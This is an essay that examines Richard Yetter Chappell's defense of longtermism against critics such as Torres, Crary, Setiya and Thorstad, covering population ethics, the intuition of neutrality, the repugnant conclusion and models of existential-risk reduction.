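# Richard Yetter Chappell's defense of longtermism against its critics

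## Longtermism, Richard Yetter Chappell and the critics

Longtermism is the view that "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time". William MacAskill, one of the Oxford philosophers who founded the effective altruism movement, defined it this way in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Richard Yetter Chappell adopts the definition unchanged in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023). Chappell is a philosopher at the University of Miami who has defended longtermism in a journal article and on a blog. The long-term future here means the thousands or millions of years that humanity may still have ahead of it, and much of longtermists' practical work goes into preventing human extinction.

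Longtermism took shape largely at Oxford. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, Toby Ord made a book-length case in *The Precipice* in 2020, and MacAskill's bestseller followed two years later with an endorsement from Elon Musk. Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, dates the change in the public mood to November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of the movement's biggest funders, declared bankruptcy. Critics had already published several of the main philosophical objections by 2021, and whether they are sound does not depend on what happened at FTX.

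### Longtermism, strong longtermism and effective altruism

MacAskill starts from the claims that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can make their lives better. In a review of *What We Owe The Future*, Krister Bykvist finds these claims close to common sense. Hardly anyone thinks a harm matters less because its victim lives later, and the Swedish constitution directs public institutions to promote a good environment for present and future generations. When politicians ignore that principle, as they often do, they fall short of an ideal they already profess. Bykvist thinks anything revolutionary in longtermism must come from the ideas MacAskill adds to these claims.

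Strong longtermism goes much further. It is the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in many of our biggest decisions. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defend it in a separate academic paper. They write that when evaluating actions, we can often ignore everything that happens in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects serve mainly to break ties. Someone can think the far future is a key priority, alongside poverty or disease, and reject all of these claims.

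Critics do not always accept the distinction. Crary complains that MacAskill presents the weaker doctrine to the public while advocating the stronger one in scholarly writing, and she directs a single argument at both. The complaint has some basis, since MacAskill did write both works, but it applies less to Chappell. In the 2023 paper, he argues only that everyone should accept the importance of the long-term future in principle, and he leaves open what to do about it.

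Effective altruism is the project of finding the best ways to help others and acting on them, and the name of the movement that pursues it. Longtermism grew up inside that movement, but a person can give to malaria charities on effective altruist grounds and still think that focusing on future millennia is misguided. Chappell lists four areas on which effective altruists have converged: global health, animal welfare, global catastrophic risks such as pandemics, and building up the movement itself. Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, doubts that we live at a uniquely decisive moment in history and would put the emphasis back on poverty and education.

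Utilitarianism is a complete moral theory on which promoting well-being is the whole of fundamental morality. Chappell argues that effective altruists need not accept this theory. They can give effective altruism a limited place in their lives and respect moral constraints, such as a ban on harming one person to help others. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, Crary (2021) allows that one might be an effective altruist without being a utilitarian, but argues that talk of doing the "most good" already assumes a detached, calculating picture of morality that many philosophers reject. If Crary is right, Chappell's attempt to find neutral ground fails because it relies on a contested view of morality.

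### Existential risk, expected value and total utilitarianism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered plague that killed everyone and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would both be existential catastrophes. A disaster that killed a billion people would not be one if civilization recovered, and much of the anger at longtermists starts from this feature of the definition.

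Since nobody knows which catastrophes will happen, longtermists reason about chances. They calculate an action's expected value by multiplying the value v of each possible outcome by its probability p and adding the results: EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …. A 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives saved, so it ranks above a 50 percent chance of saving 150, which has an expected value of 75.

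The v's depend on a theory of value. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being, so adding a happy life counts as much as the same total gain in well-being for existing people. If a good life contains 80 units of well-being, a total utilitarian considers creating one person with such a life as good as giving eight living people 10 extra units each.

Bykvist notes that maximizing expected value is not very controversial by itself. It becomes very controversial once "value" means the summed well-being of all future generations, because then we should be willing to impose huge sacrifices on our contemporaries for a very small probability of an extremely populous or happy future. MacAskill does not go that far. He keeps the ordinary permission to favor one's family and friends, the rule against violating rights for the greater good, and the assumption that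 nobody has a duty to create happy people. Bykvist asks how much more we could do for the future without violating those commitments, and finds no clear answer in MacAskill's book. The same question applies to Chappell's defense, since Chappell also tries to keep longtermism without requiring total utilitarianism.

### Chappell's writings

Chappell earned a doctorate at Princeton in 2012 and works mainly on consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their results. In an interview in *Why Philosophy?*, Chappell (2025) describes his outlook as at least broadly utilitarian and says blogging is the philosophical medium he values most. His first blog, *Philosophy, et cetera*, ran from 2004 to 2022. Its successor, *Good Thoughts*, covers moral philosophy and applied ethics and had more than 5,000 subscribers by the time of the interview. Chappell also wrote *An Introduction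 to Utilitarianism*, a free textbook, with Darius Meissner and MacAskill. It is available at utilitarianism.net, where he is lead editor.

Chappell defends longtermism mainly in two pieces. The earlier, *Review of What We Owe the Future*, appeared on Good Thoughts on August 15, 2022. Chappell, a collaborator of MacAskill's, reviews the book warmly. He compares it to Singer's *Animal Liberation*, since both were written to persuade general readers to take seriously interests they tend to overlook. He highlights two ways of helping the future: improving the values and institutions that later generations inherit, and lowering the risk of extinction. He adds that readers need not accept total utilitarianism to see that future generations matter.

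Chappell also praises the book for leaving out extreme cases. One of his examples is whether it would be worth torturing everyone alive today to cut this century's extinction risk by a tiny fraction of a percentage point. Omitting them may be sensible for a general audience, but it leaves a gap in the defense of longtermism. Critics who find longtermism frightening argue from cases like these, and a person who accepts "take more care not to wipe ourselves out" may still want to know whether the same reasoning leads to more extreme conclusions.

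*Why Not Effective Altruism?*, published in the journal *Public Affairs Quarterly*, has a wider scope. Chappell discusses four ideas that have provoked a backlash: setting priorities among good causes, choosing a well-paid career in order to donate, encouraging billionaires to give, and longtermism. The last part addresses political criticism of the movement. The discussion of longtermism takes up about seven pages of a 35-page manuscript, so its argument is compressed, and most of it concerns whether future lives have value.

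His method also limits what he can prove. He asks whether some version of effective altruism is worth pursuing, and sets aside as sociology whether actual effective altruists behave as their critics describe. He does this partly because he thinks arguments about principle can make progress, whereas he does not know where to begin with someone who thinks abolishing capitalism is the best way to improve the world. Critics of the actual movement will feel that he has not addressed their complaint.

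### Beneficentrism

Beneficentrism unites these writings. Chappell coined the word in *Beneficentrism* (2021), a post on Philosophy, et cetera, for the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important. When he moved the post to Good Thoughts, he updated it to add that promoting the general welfare should also be among one's central life projects (Chappell, 2022). He has since described beneficentrism as utilitarianism without the controversial parts.

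A beneficentrist may believe in moral constraints, care more about family than about strangers, give priority to the worst off, and value things other than welfare, as long as those values do not implausibly swamp welfare. But a beneficentrist must accept that numbers count, so that helping immensely is immensely important. Chappell thinks that almost all the important practical implications of utilitarianism follow from this much weaker claim, and that nobody can deny it and remain morally decent.

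Although Chappell is a utilitarian, deriving longtermism from utilitarianism would be a poor strategy, because most people reject the theory and could dismiss the conclusion without looking at the rest of the argument. The argument from beneficentrism is shorter. If promoting welfare matters a great deal, and future people have welfare too, then a chance to protect a very large number of them at least deserves serious moral consideration. Chappell's own version, life-affirming longtermism, adds that additional good lives make the world better, a claim that many non-utilitarians also accept.

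It is harder to say how many people share the starting point. The journalist Matt Yglesias has endorsed it by name, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Matt Yglesias on morality* (2025), and thinks it resolves 95 percent of the difficulties people have with utilitarianism. But he also says he already broadly agrees with utilitarian ideas, so his endorsement is weak evidence that the view appeals to people who don't.

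A commenter on the original post asked the better question of whether other values, such as resisting oppression, might crowd out beneficence even for someone who agrees that it is important, since people have limited time and energy. As a compromise, Chappell later suggested that such people first meet their special obligations, assuming these are limited in scope, and then treat effective altruism as an especially excellent use of what remains. Anyone who thinks the demands of justice are close to unlimited will have little left over, so beneficentrism may be true and still have little effect on what they should do.

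### The critics and their objections

Émile P. Torres, an intellectual historian who earlier published as Phil Torres, once defended longtermism in a book. But *Against longtermism* (2021) calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today", chiefly because it could excuse atrocity and the neglect of people now alive. Torres has since extended this hostility to effective altruism as a whole, which *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) calls a dangerous cult. Yet Torres does not reject concern for the future. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs, says that we ought to care equally about people whenever they exist, which is also one of Chappell's starting points.

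Crary, a moral philosopher, argues that effective altruists and longtermists cannot see structural injustice from their abstract standpoint and end up protecting the institutions that produce it. Crary also edited a 2023 collection of critical essays, *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen. Chappell's (2023) *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* is subtitled "Critical Essays that demonstrate the need for Effective Altruism".

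Amia Srinivasan, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote the foreword to the same collection. In it, Srinivasan calls for political critique, which means judging a movement by its effects on the world and on who holds power, not merely by what its members say about it. In an earlier essay, from 2015, Srinivasan asks how anyone could put a number on the consequences of radically reorganizing society.

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, published a review of MacAskill's book in the *Boston Review* on the same day Chappell published his. Setiya questions whether adding happy people to the world makes it better, and so whether extinction would be as great a loss as MacAskill supposes. David Thorstad, a philosopher who co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, argues that reducing existential risk may be worth far less than longtermists calculate if the risk stays high century after century.

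These objections fall into three kinds, and some of the critics make more than one.

- Objections about value concern what is good. Setiya's doubt about creating happy people belongs here, as does Crary's claim that sums of well-being across populations are morally empty.
- Objections about probability grant that the future could be immensely valuable and dispute whether anything we do now is likely enough to improve it, or whether we could tell. Thorstad's argument is of this kind.
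- Objections about effects in the world concern what happens when people believe in longtermism and fund it. Torres, Crary and Srinivasan all make them.

Answering one kind of criticism may not answer another. Crary admires Setiya's review but faults it for treating longtermism as only a set of ideas, when it is also an ideology backed by money and institutions. Crary would presumably make the same criticism of Chappell. Conversely, evidence that longtermist donors have spent money badly would not show that future lives lack value.

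Chappell has not answered all five critics in the same way. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?* he quotes Crary and Srinivasan to rebut them and cites Setiya for the objection about extinction. He does not cite Torres, and he mentions Thorstad only as an editor of the collection. Where his arguments answer a charge that Torres also makes, they do so indirectly.

### The defense as a chain of premises

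Chappell does not number the steps of the defense, but it comes down to three claims:

1. Future lives have value.
2. Some feasible actions improve the prospects of those lives in expectation.
3. Accepting this does not license harming people alive today or neglecting them.

If future lives have value and we can improve their prospects, we have a reason to act for their sake. To show that this is a "key moral priority", Chappell also needs the amount at stake to be large, so he relies on the number of people who could live if humanity survives. Longtermism could be true even if some people used it as an excuse for harm or neglect. But if it really did require atrocities or indifference to the poor, most readers would take that as proof that one of the earlier steps was false, so Chappell also needs his claim about harm and neglect.

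## Why future lives count, with or without total utilitarianism

Chappell argues for the value of future lives in four steps. People matter equally whenever they live. Good lives make the world better, so their absence is a loss. People who already exist can still have a stronger claim on us than people who merely might. But when enough future lives are at stake, even the weaker reasons to bring them about become very strong. *QB* (Chappell 2024), an excerpt from the co-written book *Questioning Beneficence*, repeats much of this from the 2023 paper and adds several replies to objections, including one to Torres by name.

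### People far away and people who may never exist

Chappell begins with foreign aid. Most of his readers already agree that we should not ignore children dying of malaria just because they live on another continent. He argues that distance in time is no more significant in itself than distance in space, so we should not give strict priority to people alive now. MacAskill makes the same point with a hiker who drops a shard of glass. If a child cuts herself on it, the injury is just as bad whether it happens next week or in a hundred years.

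Michael Plant, a researcher at Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, thinks the comparison leaves out an important difference. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, but most people of the far future are hypothetical, because whether they ever exist depends on our choices. In his book review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant asks how anyone could benefit or harm a person who does not exist, such as James Bond. If hypothetical people don't count, future people count in theory but hardly at all in practice. Plant complains that MacAskill calls his premises simple in chapter 1 but takes up this problem only in chapter 8, where he quickly dismisses the opposing view without explaining why anyone holds it.

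The complaint fits MacAskill's book better than Chappell's paper. Chappell acknowledges that the distinction between improving lives and enabling them to exist is more serious, and he spends most of his discussion on it. The comparison with distance shows only that someone who will definitely be alive in 2150 counts as much as someone alive today. Extinction would stop people from ever existing, so we need a separate argument to show that it is bad.

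Plant also raises the non-identity problem. Large policies change when people meet and conceive children, and therefore who will exist. Suppose a policy leads to a happy Bob instead of a less happy Angela. The policy has not made anyone better off, because Angela never exists and existing is not better for Bob than never existing. Plant concludes that we cannot improve the lives of far-future people and can only replace them with others. That is hard to accept, since it would also mean that a government whose policies poisoned the rivers of the 23rd century had harmed almost nobody living then.

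Chappell's solution appeals to impersonal reasons, which are reasons to improve the world that don't depend on benefiting anyone in particular. A world with Bob in it is better than a world with Angela, even though nobody benefits. He thinks the same concern for a better world should lead us to prefer a flourishing future to an empty one.

A critic can accept the judgment about Bob and still reject the judgment about the empty world. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit separates choices that leave the number of people the same from choices that change it, and says that the second kind raise the hardest questions. Someone might hold that if a person is going to live, it should be a happy person, without thinking that anybody needs to live. Chappell compares this position to promising. We ought to keep the promises we make, but we have no reason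 to make promises just so that we can keep them. He finds this idea bleak when applied to people, because it implies that we are no better than nothing at all. Evidently not everyone finds this objection decisive, since Johann Frick has built a theory of population ethics on conditional reasons of this sort.

In a related argument that Chappell quotes, Torres says "there can't be anything bad about Being Extinct", the state of the world once everyone is gone, because nobody would be around to suffer the loss. Chappell calls this the "Epicurean fallacy", after the ancient argument that death cannot harm us because we won't be there. Being dead is not a bad condition, but death can still be bad compared with the life it cuts short. Likewise, an empty world contains nothing bad but may still be far worse than a flourishing one.

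The reply defeats the argument as Torres states it, because a loss that nobody experiences can still be a loss. It does not show that the absence of future generations is a loss. An early death deprives a particular person of years they would have enjoyed, but there is no such person when a generation is never conceived, so Torres can accept that death is bad while denying that the absence of that generation is bad. Chappell himself says only that the badness of death should help us see that extinction *could* be worse, and he needs impersonal reasons to show that it is.

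### Extra weight for people who already exist

Chappell thinks we have strong person-directed reasons to care about people who already exist, and weaker impersonal reasons to bring additional good lives into existence. He calls this combination a commonsense hybrid. He uses it to explain why having an extra child is no substitute for saving a child you see drowning, which is hard to explain under total utilitarianism.

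Jakob Lohmar, commenting on the excerpt, thinks the intuition depends heavily on the example. If you could either double the happiness of someone who is already happy or create a second person who is just as happy and grateful to be alive, he thinks creating the second person would be the right decision. If so, the drowning child example may be compelling partly because a child's death is horrifying, and existing people may deserve less extra weight than the example suggests. That would help longtermists, because future lives would count for more.

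Other people resist the idea that future lives have value because they fear it would oblige them to have children. Chappell compares them to someone who thinks the only way to reject forced organ donation is to deny that the lives of kidney patients matter. We can value those lives and still think that giving up a kidney goes beyond duty, and he thinks a coerced pregnancy would violate bodily autonomy even more gravely. The comparison shows that someone can accept the value of future lives without accepting a duty to procreate, which is all Chappell needs here. It will not persuade anyone that future lives have value, since a kidney patient exists and suffers without the kidney, whereas a child who is never conceived does not suffer.

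### How the weaker reasons add up

Even if future lives have some value, protecting them might not be a priority. Plant makes this point with a parody of MacAskill's premises: philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better. It does not follow that improving philosophers' lives is a key moral priority. But Chappell writes that when enough value is at stake, even the weaker reasons "may add up to be very significant indeed".

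Chappell gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate how this could work. If each possible future life has one hundredth of the weight of a living person, a trillion such lives weigh as much as 10 billion living people, which is more than everyone alive today. A trillion is modest by longtermist standards. Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics*, calculates that if humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present population, 8 trillion more people will live. At one hundredth each, they would weigh as much as 80 billion living people.

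This result depends on adding the reasons up without limit. Suppose instead that each additional life adds slightly less than the one before, according to the formula W = n / (100 + n), where n is the number of future lives in billions and W is their combined weight in billions of living people. The first lives still weigh about one hundredth each. But a trillion lives weigh as much as 909 million living people, 8 trillion weigh as much as 988 million, and the combined weight never reaches a billion, however many lives are added. Under this formula, extinction would still be an enormous loss, but it would no longer outweigh everything at stake for people alive today, and making an already long future longer would hardly matter.

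Chappell has remarked that some people may want to reason in roughly this way, giving extra weight to avoiding unacceptable outcomes such as early extinction and less to "luxury benefits" such as further population growth. His claim that avoiding extinction should be a very high priority can still hold under this weighting, but the astronomical figures that many longtermists cite would lose most of their usual significance.

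The choice between the two ways of adding also affects how far Chappell can distance himself from total utilitarianism. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres imagines two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, when 100 trillion people could still come to exist. The expected number of lives is the same, so Torres says that Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin. For someone who gives future lives one hundredth of the usual weight, the extinction button counts as saving only 10,000 living people, so saving the million is clearly better. But if 10 quadrillion people could come to exist, the two buttons are equal again, because a fixed discount only raises the number of future people needed to outweigh the living.

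Torres claims in *Against longtermism* that longtermism is utilitarianism repackaged. Torres dismisses most denials as attempts to deflect criticism, arguing that the movement is deeply utilitarian "at least in practice". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to Torres, argues that total utilitarianism is not an inherent part of longtermism.

The charge misdescribes Chappell's premises. He gives existing people extra weight, and his argument leaves room for a right not to have one's body used for the greater good. But if the value of future lives adds up without limit and there are enough of them, his hybrid view and total utilitarianism will usually support giving money to the same causes. Torres has a point about practice in those cases. Chappell could avoid it by accepting a limit on that value, but his conclusion would then be less sweeping.

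### Setiya and the intuition of neutrality

Setiya's doubt about creating happy people rests on the intuition of neutrality. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for it is that morality favors making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele 2022) quotes a passage in which Setiya compares world peace, the death of 99 percent of humanity, and extinction. Many people would see the biggest difference between peace and the death of 99 percent. Longtermists see it between the death of 99 percent and extinction, because the survivors could have trillions of descendants. If neutrality is right, the absence of those trillions does not make extinction worse.

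Chappell replies in his blog post *Puzzles for Everyone* that Setiya offers a false choice between total utilitarianism and neutrality, and never mentions neutrality's drawbacks. Neutrality implies that a future utopia is no better than a barren rock, and that a good enough party for people alive today could more than make up for the end of all future life. If Cleopatra had chosen such a party two thousand years ago, no one alive today would have existed.

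One commenter objected that the Cleopatra example misleads us because we already exist. We picture someone taking our lives away, whereas people who never exist lose nothing. The objection seems right about the Cleopatra example, but the barren rock example raises the same difficulty without our having to imagine losing our own lives.

Setiya has a better answer available. In a passage reproduced by Long Now Boston, a group that encourages long-term thinking, he describes an alternative on which "size doesn't matter in itself" and we should care about the continuation of the human story. Humanity has unfinished business, including injustice to put right and creativity it has never used. Someone who takes this view can say that a utopia is better than a barren rock and that extinction would be terrible, without saying that extinction is a thousand times worse if a thousand times as many people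 would have lived. Chappell's objection works against people who think nothing is lost when humanity ends, but it does not show that we should measure the loss by counting lives.

MacAskill tried to rule out neutrality with a shorter argument. A woman with a vitamin deficiency can have no child, have a child now who will suffer from migraines, or take supplements and later have a child who won't. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having one must be exactly as good as having the other, which is absurd. Setiya answers that neutral does not mean equally good. He says being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, but that doesn't make being a philosopher equally good whatever the pay. In the comments on his post, Chappell acknowledges that philosophers designed parity to work this way. Plant was right that MacAskill dismissed neutrality too quickly.

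Katie Steele, a philosopher at the Australian National University, raises a more serious difficulty, which she draws from the philosophers John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz. The numbers below show how well each person's life goes.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | never exists |
| Mixed | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Equal is plausibly better than Mixed, because it contains more well-being, shared evenly. Neutrality implies that Equal is not better than Start, because Equal only adds a good life. But if Mixed were better than Start, Equal would be too. So Mixed is not better than Start, even though the second person gains and nobody loses. Broome calls neutrality "greedy" because adding a supposedly neutral life can cancel out gains and losses for people who already exist.

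This creates trouble for Setiya's own example of world peace. Peace would bring many new people into existence, so Steele thinks neutrality plausibly makes peace incomparable with extinction, even though it would be a huge gain for everyone alive. How greedy the neutrality is depends on how we compare populations of the same size, and Steele allows that some version of neutrality may be defensible.

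In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025), the philosopher Melinda Roberts restricts neutrality to cases where no other available outcome is better for the additional people. Adding the third person at wellbeing level 1 is then not neutral when that person could have had 3, so it can make things worse. Roberts can still say that a world without her third child would be exactly as good. Chappell's case against neutrality is strongest against the unrestricted form, and his barren rock example is not enough to refute versions like hers.

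### The asymmetry and futures full of suffering

Almost everyone thinks that adding miserable lives is bad. The asymmetry combines this view with the claim that adding happy lives is merely neutral. Chappell argues in a footnote that this seems to make voluntary extinction the best possible outcome. Any future carries some risk of miserable lives. Extinction would remove that risk, and the happy lives it prevented would not count as a loss. He considers this absurd and so rejects the asymmetry.

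A defender could reply that happy lives can compensate for miserable ones even though they give us no reason to create them for their own sake. Greedy neutrality may support this reply, since lives that can offset harms to existing people might also offset the misery of some future people. Extinction would then not be better than a mostly happy future, but it would not be worse either, so Chappell's complaint about the barren rock would still apply.

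Chappell had already argued against the asymmetry in his 2017 paper "Rethinking the Asymmetry". According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell’s “Rethinking the Asymmetry”*, a core premise of his argument is that it is intrinsically good for "awesome lives" to exist, meaning lives of very high quality by whatever standard one accepts. Many readers will find this premise obvious, but someone who sincerely holds the asymmetry already denies it, so the argument is more likely to persuade people who are still undecided.

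People who accept the asymmetry can still be longtermists. If miserable lives are bad, a future containing astronomical numbers of them would be a catastrophe, and Chappell thinks that reducing any non-trivial risk of such a future should plausibly be a key moral priority. Longtermists call these S-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering. On this view, preventing a cruel and permanent tyranny is still urgent, but preventing a painless extinction matters much less. To defend longtermists who focus on human survival, Chappell therefore also needs to claim that good lives are good.

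### The repugnant conclusion

A puzzle from Derek Parfit makes many philosophers hesitate to say that good lives are good. A population of 10 billion people with 80 units of well-being each has a total of 800 billion. A population of 801 billion people with 1 unit each, whose lives are barely worth living, has a larger total, so total utilitarians must call it better. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. Setiya treats it as a reason to reject the total view. MacAskill and 28 other philosophers have signed a statement that the conclusion is not decisive against that view, but Plant points out that many still reject the total view outright.

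Chappell replies that denying value to new lives does not solve the problem. We want to say that the flourishing population is better than the enormous drab one, and that utopia is better than a barren rock. The total view supports only the second judgment. Neutrality supports neither, because it treats populations of different sizes as merely on a par. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears report formal proofs that every theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion must reject at least one highly plausible principle.

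Chappell adds that the same puzzle arises within a single life. If good moments simply add up, a long enough life of drab moments, each barely better than nothing, would be better than a century in utopia, which seems wrong. But we can't avoid this by calling additional good moments neutral, because then an early death would be no loss to us. Chappell suggests that whatever principle solves the puzzle within a life should also solve it for populations. If no principle can, everyone has to accept some repugnant implications.

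The parallel is weaker than he suggests. An extra year of life is good for a person who already exists, so a person-directed reason can explain its value, but creating a new life benefits no such person. Someone could therefore consistently value extra time within a life while remaining neutral about extra lives. The solutions may also differ. Perhaps the century in utopia is better because it contains friendships and projects that develop over time, while the drab life never amounts to anything. That would help explain what makes one person's life go well, but not how to compare 10 billion separate people with 801 billion.

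Some critics accept a kind of neutrality even within lives, holding that it is good to satisfy people's existing desires but neutral to give them new ones and satisfy those. Chappell answers with the example of a depressed teenager who temporarily loses all desires but has a happy future ahead. It would be bad for this teenager to die, and this is hard to explain if only present desires count. The example supports his claim that future good within a life has value, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of lives that have not begun.

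The parallel does show that the repugnant conclusion is a poor reason to adopt neutrality. Anyone who wants to avoid the drab life already needs some way to give quality more weight than quantity, and can try applying it to populations before concluding that new lives have no value.

Chappell mainly places his hope in variable value views, on which the value of additional lives depends on how many others there are. He also mentions perfectionism, which gives special importance to excellent lives, but admits that he is far from confident in any solution. The usual variable value views make extra lives count for less as the population grows, and some cap their total value, much as the formula W = n / (100 + n) does. If Chappell adopted such a cap to escape the repugnant conclusion, he could still say that early extinction would be a terrible loss, but not that it gets worse in proportion to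 the trillions of people who might have lived.

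## Whether small and uncertain chances can justify reducing existential risk

Even if future lives have value, we have a reason to act for their sake only if we can make them more likely. Nobody knows the odds that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) will end humanity. Chappell thinks this uncertainty supports precaution. Thorstad objects that surviving this century may be much less valuable than longtermists suppose.

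### X-risk agnosticism

Chappell describes himself as an agnostic about existential risk. He thinks a global catastrophe this century is fairly unlikely, but he is very unsure. He compares the situation to living near a nuclear power plant. You might put the chance of a catastrophic failure in your lifetime below one in 1,000, worry more about car accidents, and still want the plant to have safety engineers. Human extinction would be far worse than a reactor accident, so unless someone can push the odds down to about one in a million, Chappell thinks society should spend some money on studying and reducing the risk.

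Chappell is also agnostic about how to estimate the odds. One could start from the fact that humanity has never wiped itself out, or from the absence of visible alien civilizations, which may mean that something tends to destroy intelligent species before they spread. One could also defer to experts on each threat or judge the arguments oneself. Philosophers call doubt about which method to trust higher-order uncertainty, and Chappell responds to it by giving each method some credence. For example, a person might be 90 percent confident in a method that puts the risk at one in 10,000 and 10 percent confident in a method that puts it at one in 10. Their overall estimate would be about 1 percent, a hundred times what their favored method implies.

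Chappell leans towards 1 percent and considers anything from 0.1 to 5 percent reasonable. He admits that he basically made these numbers up, but the case for precaution holds even if the true figure is ten times lower. It is a case for modest spending, and Chappell rejects devoting 99.9 percent of the world's resources to the problem.

The case also doesn't depend on future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman have argued that reducing such risks passes an ordinary cost-benefit test that counts only the benefits to people already alive. Someone could accept this and still reject longtermism. A longtermist has to add that surviving this century would probably, or at least possibly, lead to a very long future.

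### Thorstad's model and the time of perils

Thorstad challenges the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value in *High risk, low reward*, a *Philosophy and Public Affairs* paper that Chappell cites in a 2022 version. He grants longtermists expected value reasoning and even total utilitarianism's way of adding up lives, so that they cannot dismiss his conclusion by rejecting his ethics.

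His simplest model comes from Toby Ord. In it, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the whole future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20 percent, humanity will probably not last long, so the future is worth only four centuries like ours, compared with 999 if r is 0.1 percent.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting the century itself and everything that may follow, so the gain is f × r × v/r = f × v, which does not depend on r. When r is higher, the same fractional cut prevents more risk, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly.

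So on this model, halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk started at 20 percent or 2 percent. Cutting it by one trillionth is worth one trillionth of a century, which is one year of one person's life if 10 billion people are alive throughout. Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty might well be worth more.

Longtermists can change the model's assumptions in their favor, but he finds that most changes help their case little while risk stays high. If each century's value grows in proportion to its number, a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk gains half a century's worth of value at today's level. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut gains 4.5 centuries' worth. If value is constant, even cutting the risk by 10 percent in every future century gains only five-ninths of a century's worth.

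The gain is much larger on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk falls to q after this century, surviving this century is worth v/q, and the gain from our action becomes f × r × v/q. Thorstad's own formula allows the dangerous period to last any number of centuries, and it reduces to this one when the period lasts one century. The table shows the gain, in centuries of value, from cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in this century only.

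| Later risk per century | 1 century of peril | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The first column of results comes from the short formula, and the others are Thorstad's. (One sentence in his draft gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but his formula gives 16 for that risk.) The gain is large only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is tiny. With 50 dangerous centuries ahead, humanity will almost certainly not reach safety, so surviving this century achieves little.

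Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect such a drop. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but Thorstad finds the idea short on details. Greater international unity, for example, would make governments care about more people, but the effect would be much smaller than longtermists need. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population united with everyone else, its government would care about only 20 times as many people. For China and India, which each have more than 15 percent, the factor would be below seven.

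Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument that Thorstad takes more seriously. As societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that in this model the danger comes from consumption, whereas longtermists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

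These are good reasons to doubt that safety will arrive by itself. But in a footnote Thorstad sets aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the time of perils, because it raises questions too large for the paper. Chappell considers this one of two plausible routes to safety, since an AI aligned with human values might be much better at stopping threats than at creating them. The other is settling distant star systems, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. Both are speculative, as Chappell says, and a powerful AI is also among the dangers he wants to guard against.

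### Ruling high stakes in

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, posted on October 21, 2025, Chappell argues that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable to justify reducing existential risk, and he doesn't claim that it is. He builds on a 2010 paper by Ord and colleagues, who observed that when an argument puts the probability of a disaster extremely low, the chance that the argument is mistaken may matter more than its estimate. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument fails, in which case the risk would be 1 percent. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000.

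The same reasoning applies to Thorstad's models. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth gains 0.1 centuries if the risk stays constant, and 200 centuries if it drops to 0.01 percent after this century. Someone who gives the constant risk a 99 percent chance and the drop a 1 percent chance should expect a gain of (0.99 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 200), or about 2.1 centuries. Almost all of that gain comes from the model they give a 1 percent chance. Chappell concludes that a critic has to show that a high-stakes model is "vanishingly" unlikely.

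His arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the 1 percent credence. If we give the second model a credence of one in 100,000, the expected gain is 0.102 centuries, hardly more than the constant-risk model gives by itself. The two models contribute equally at a credence of about one in 2,000. So the argument that a probably false hypothesis is still important works here only if the hypothesis deserves a credence somewhere above one in 2,000, or if the safe future would be worth much more than these figures allow.

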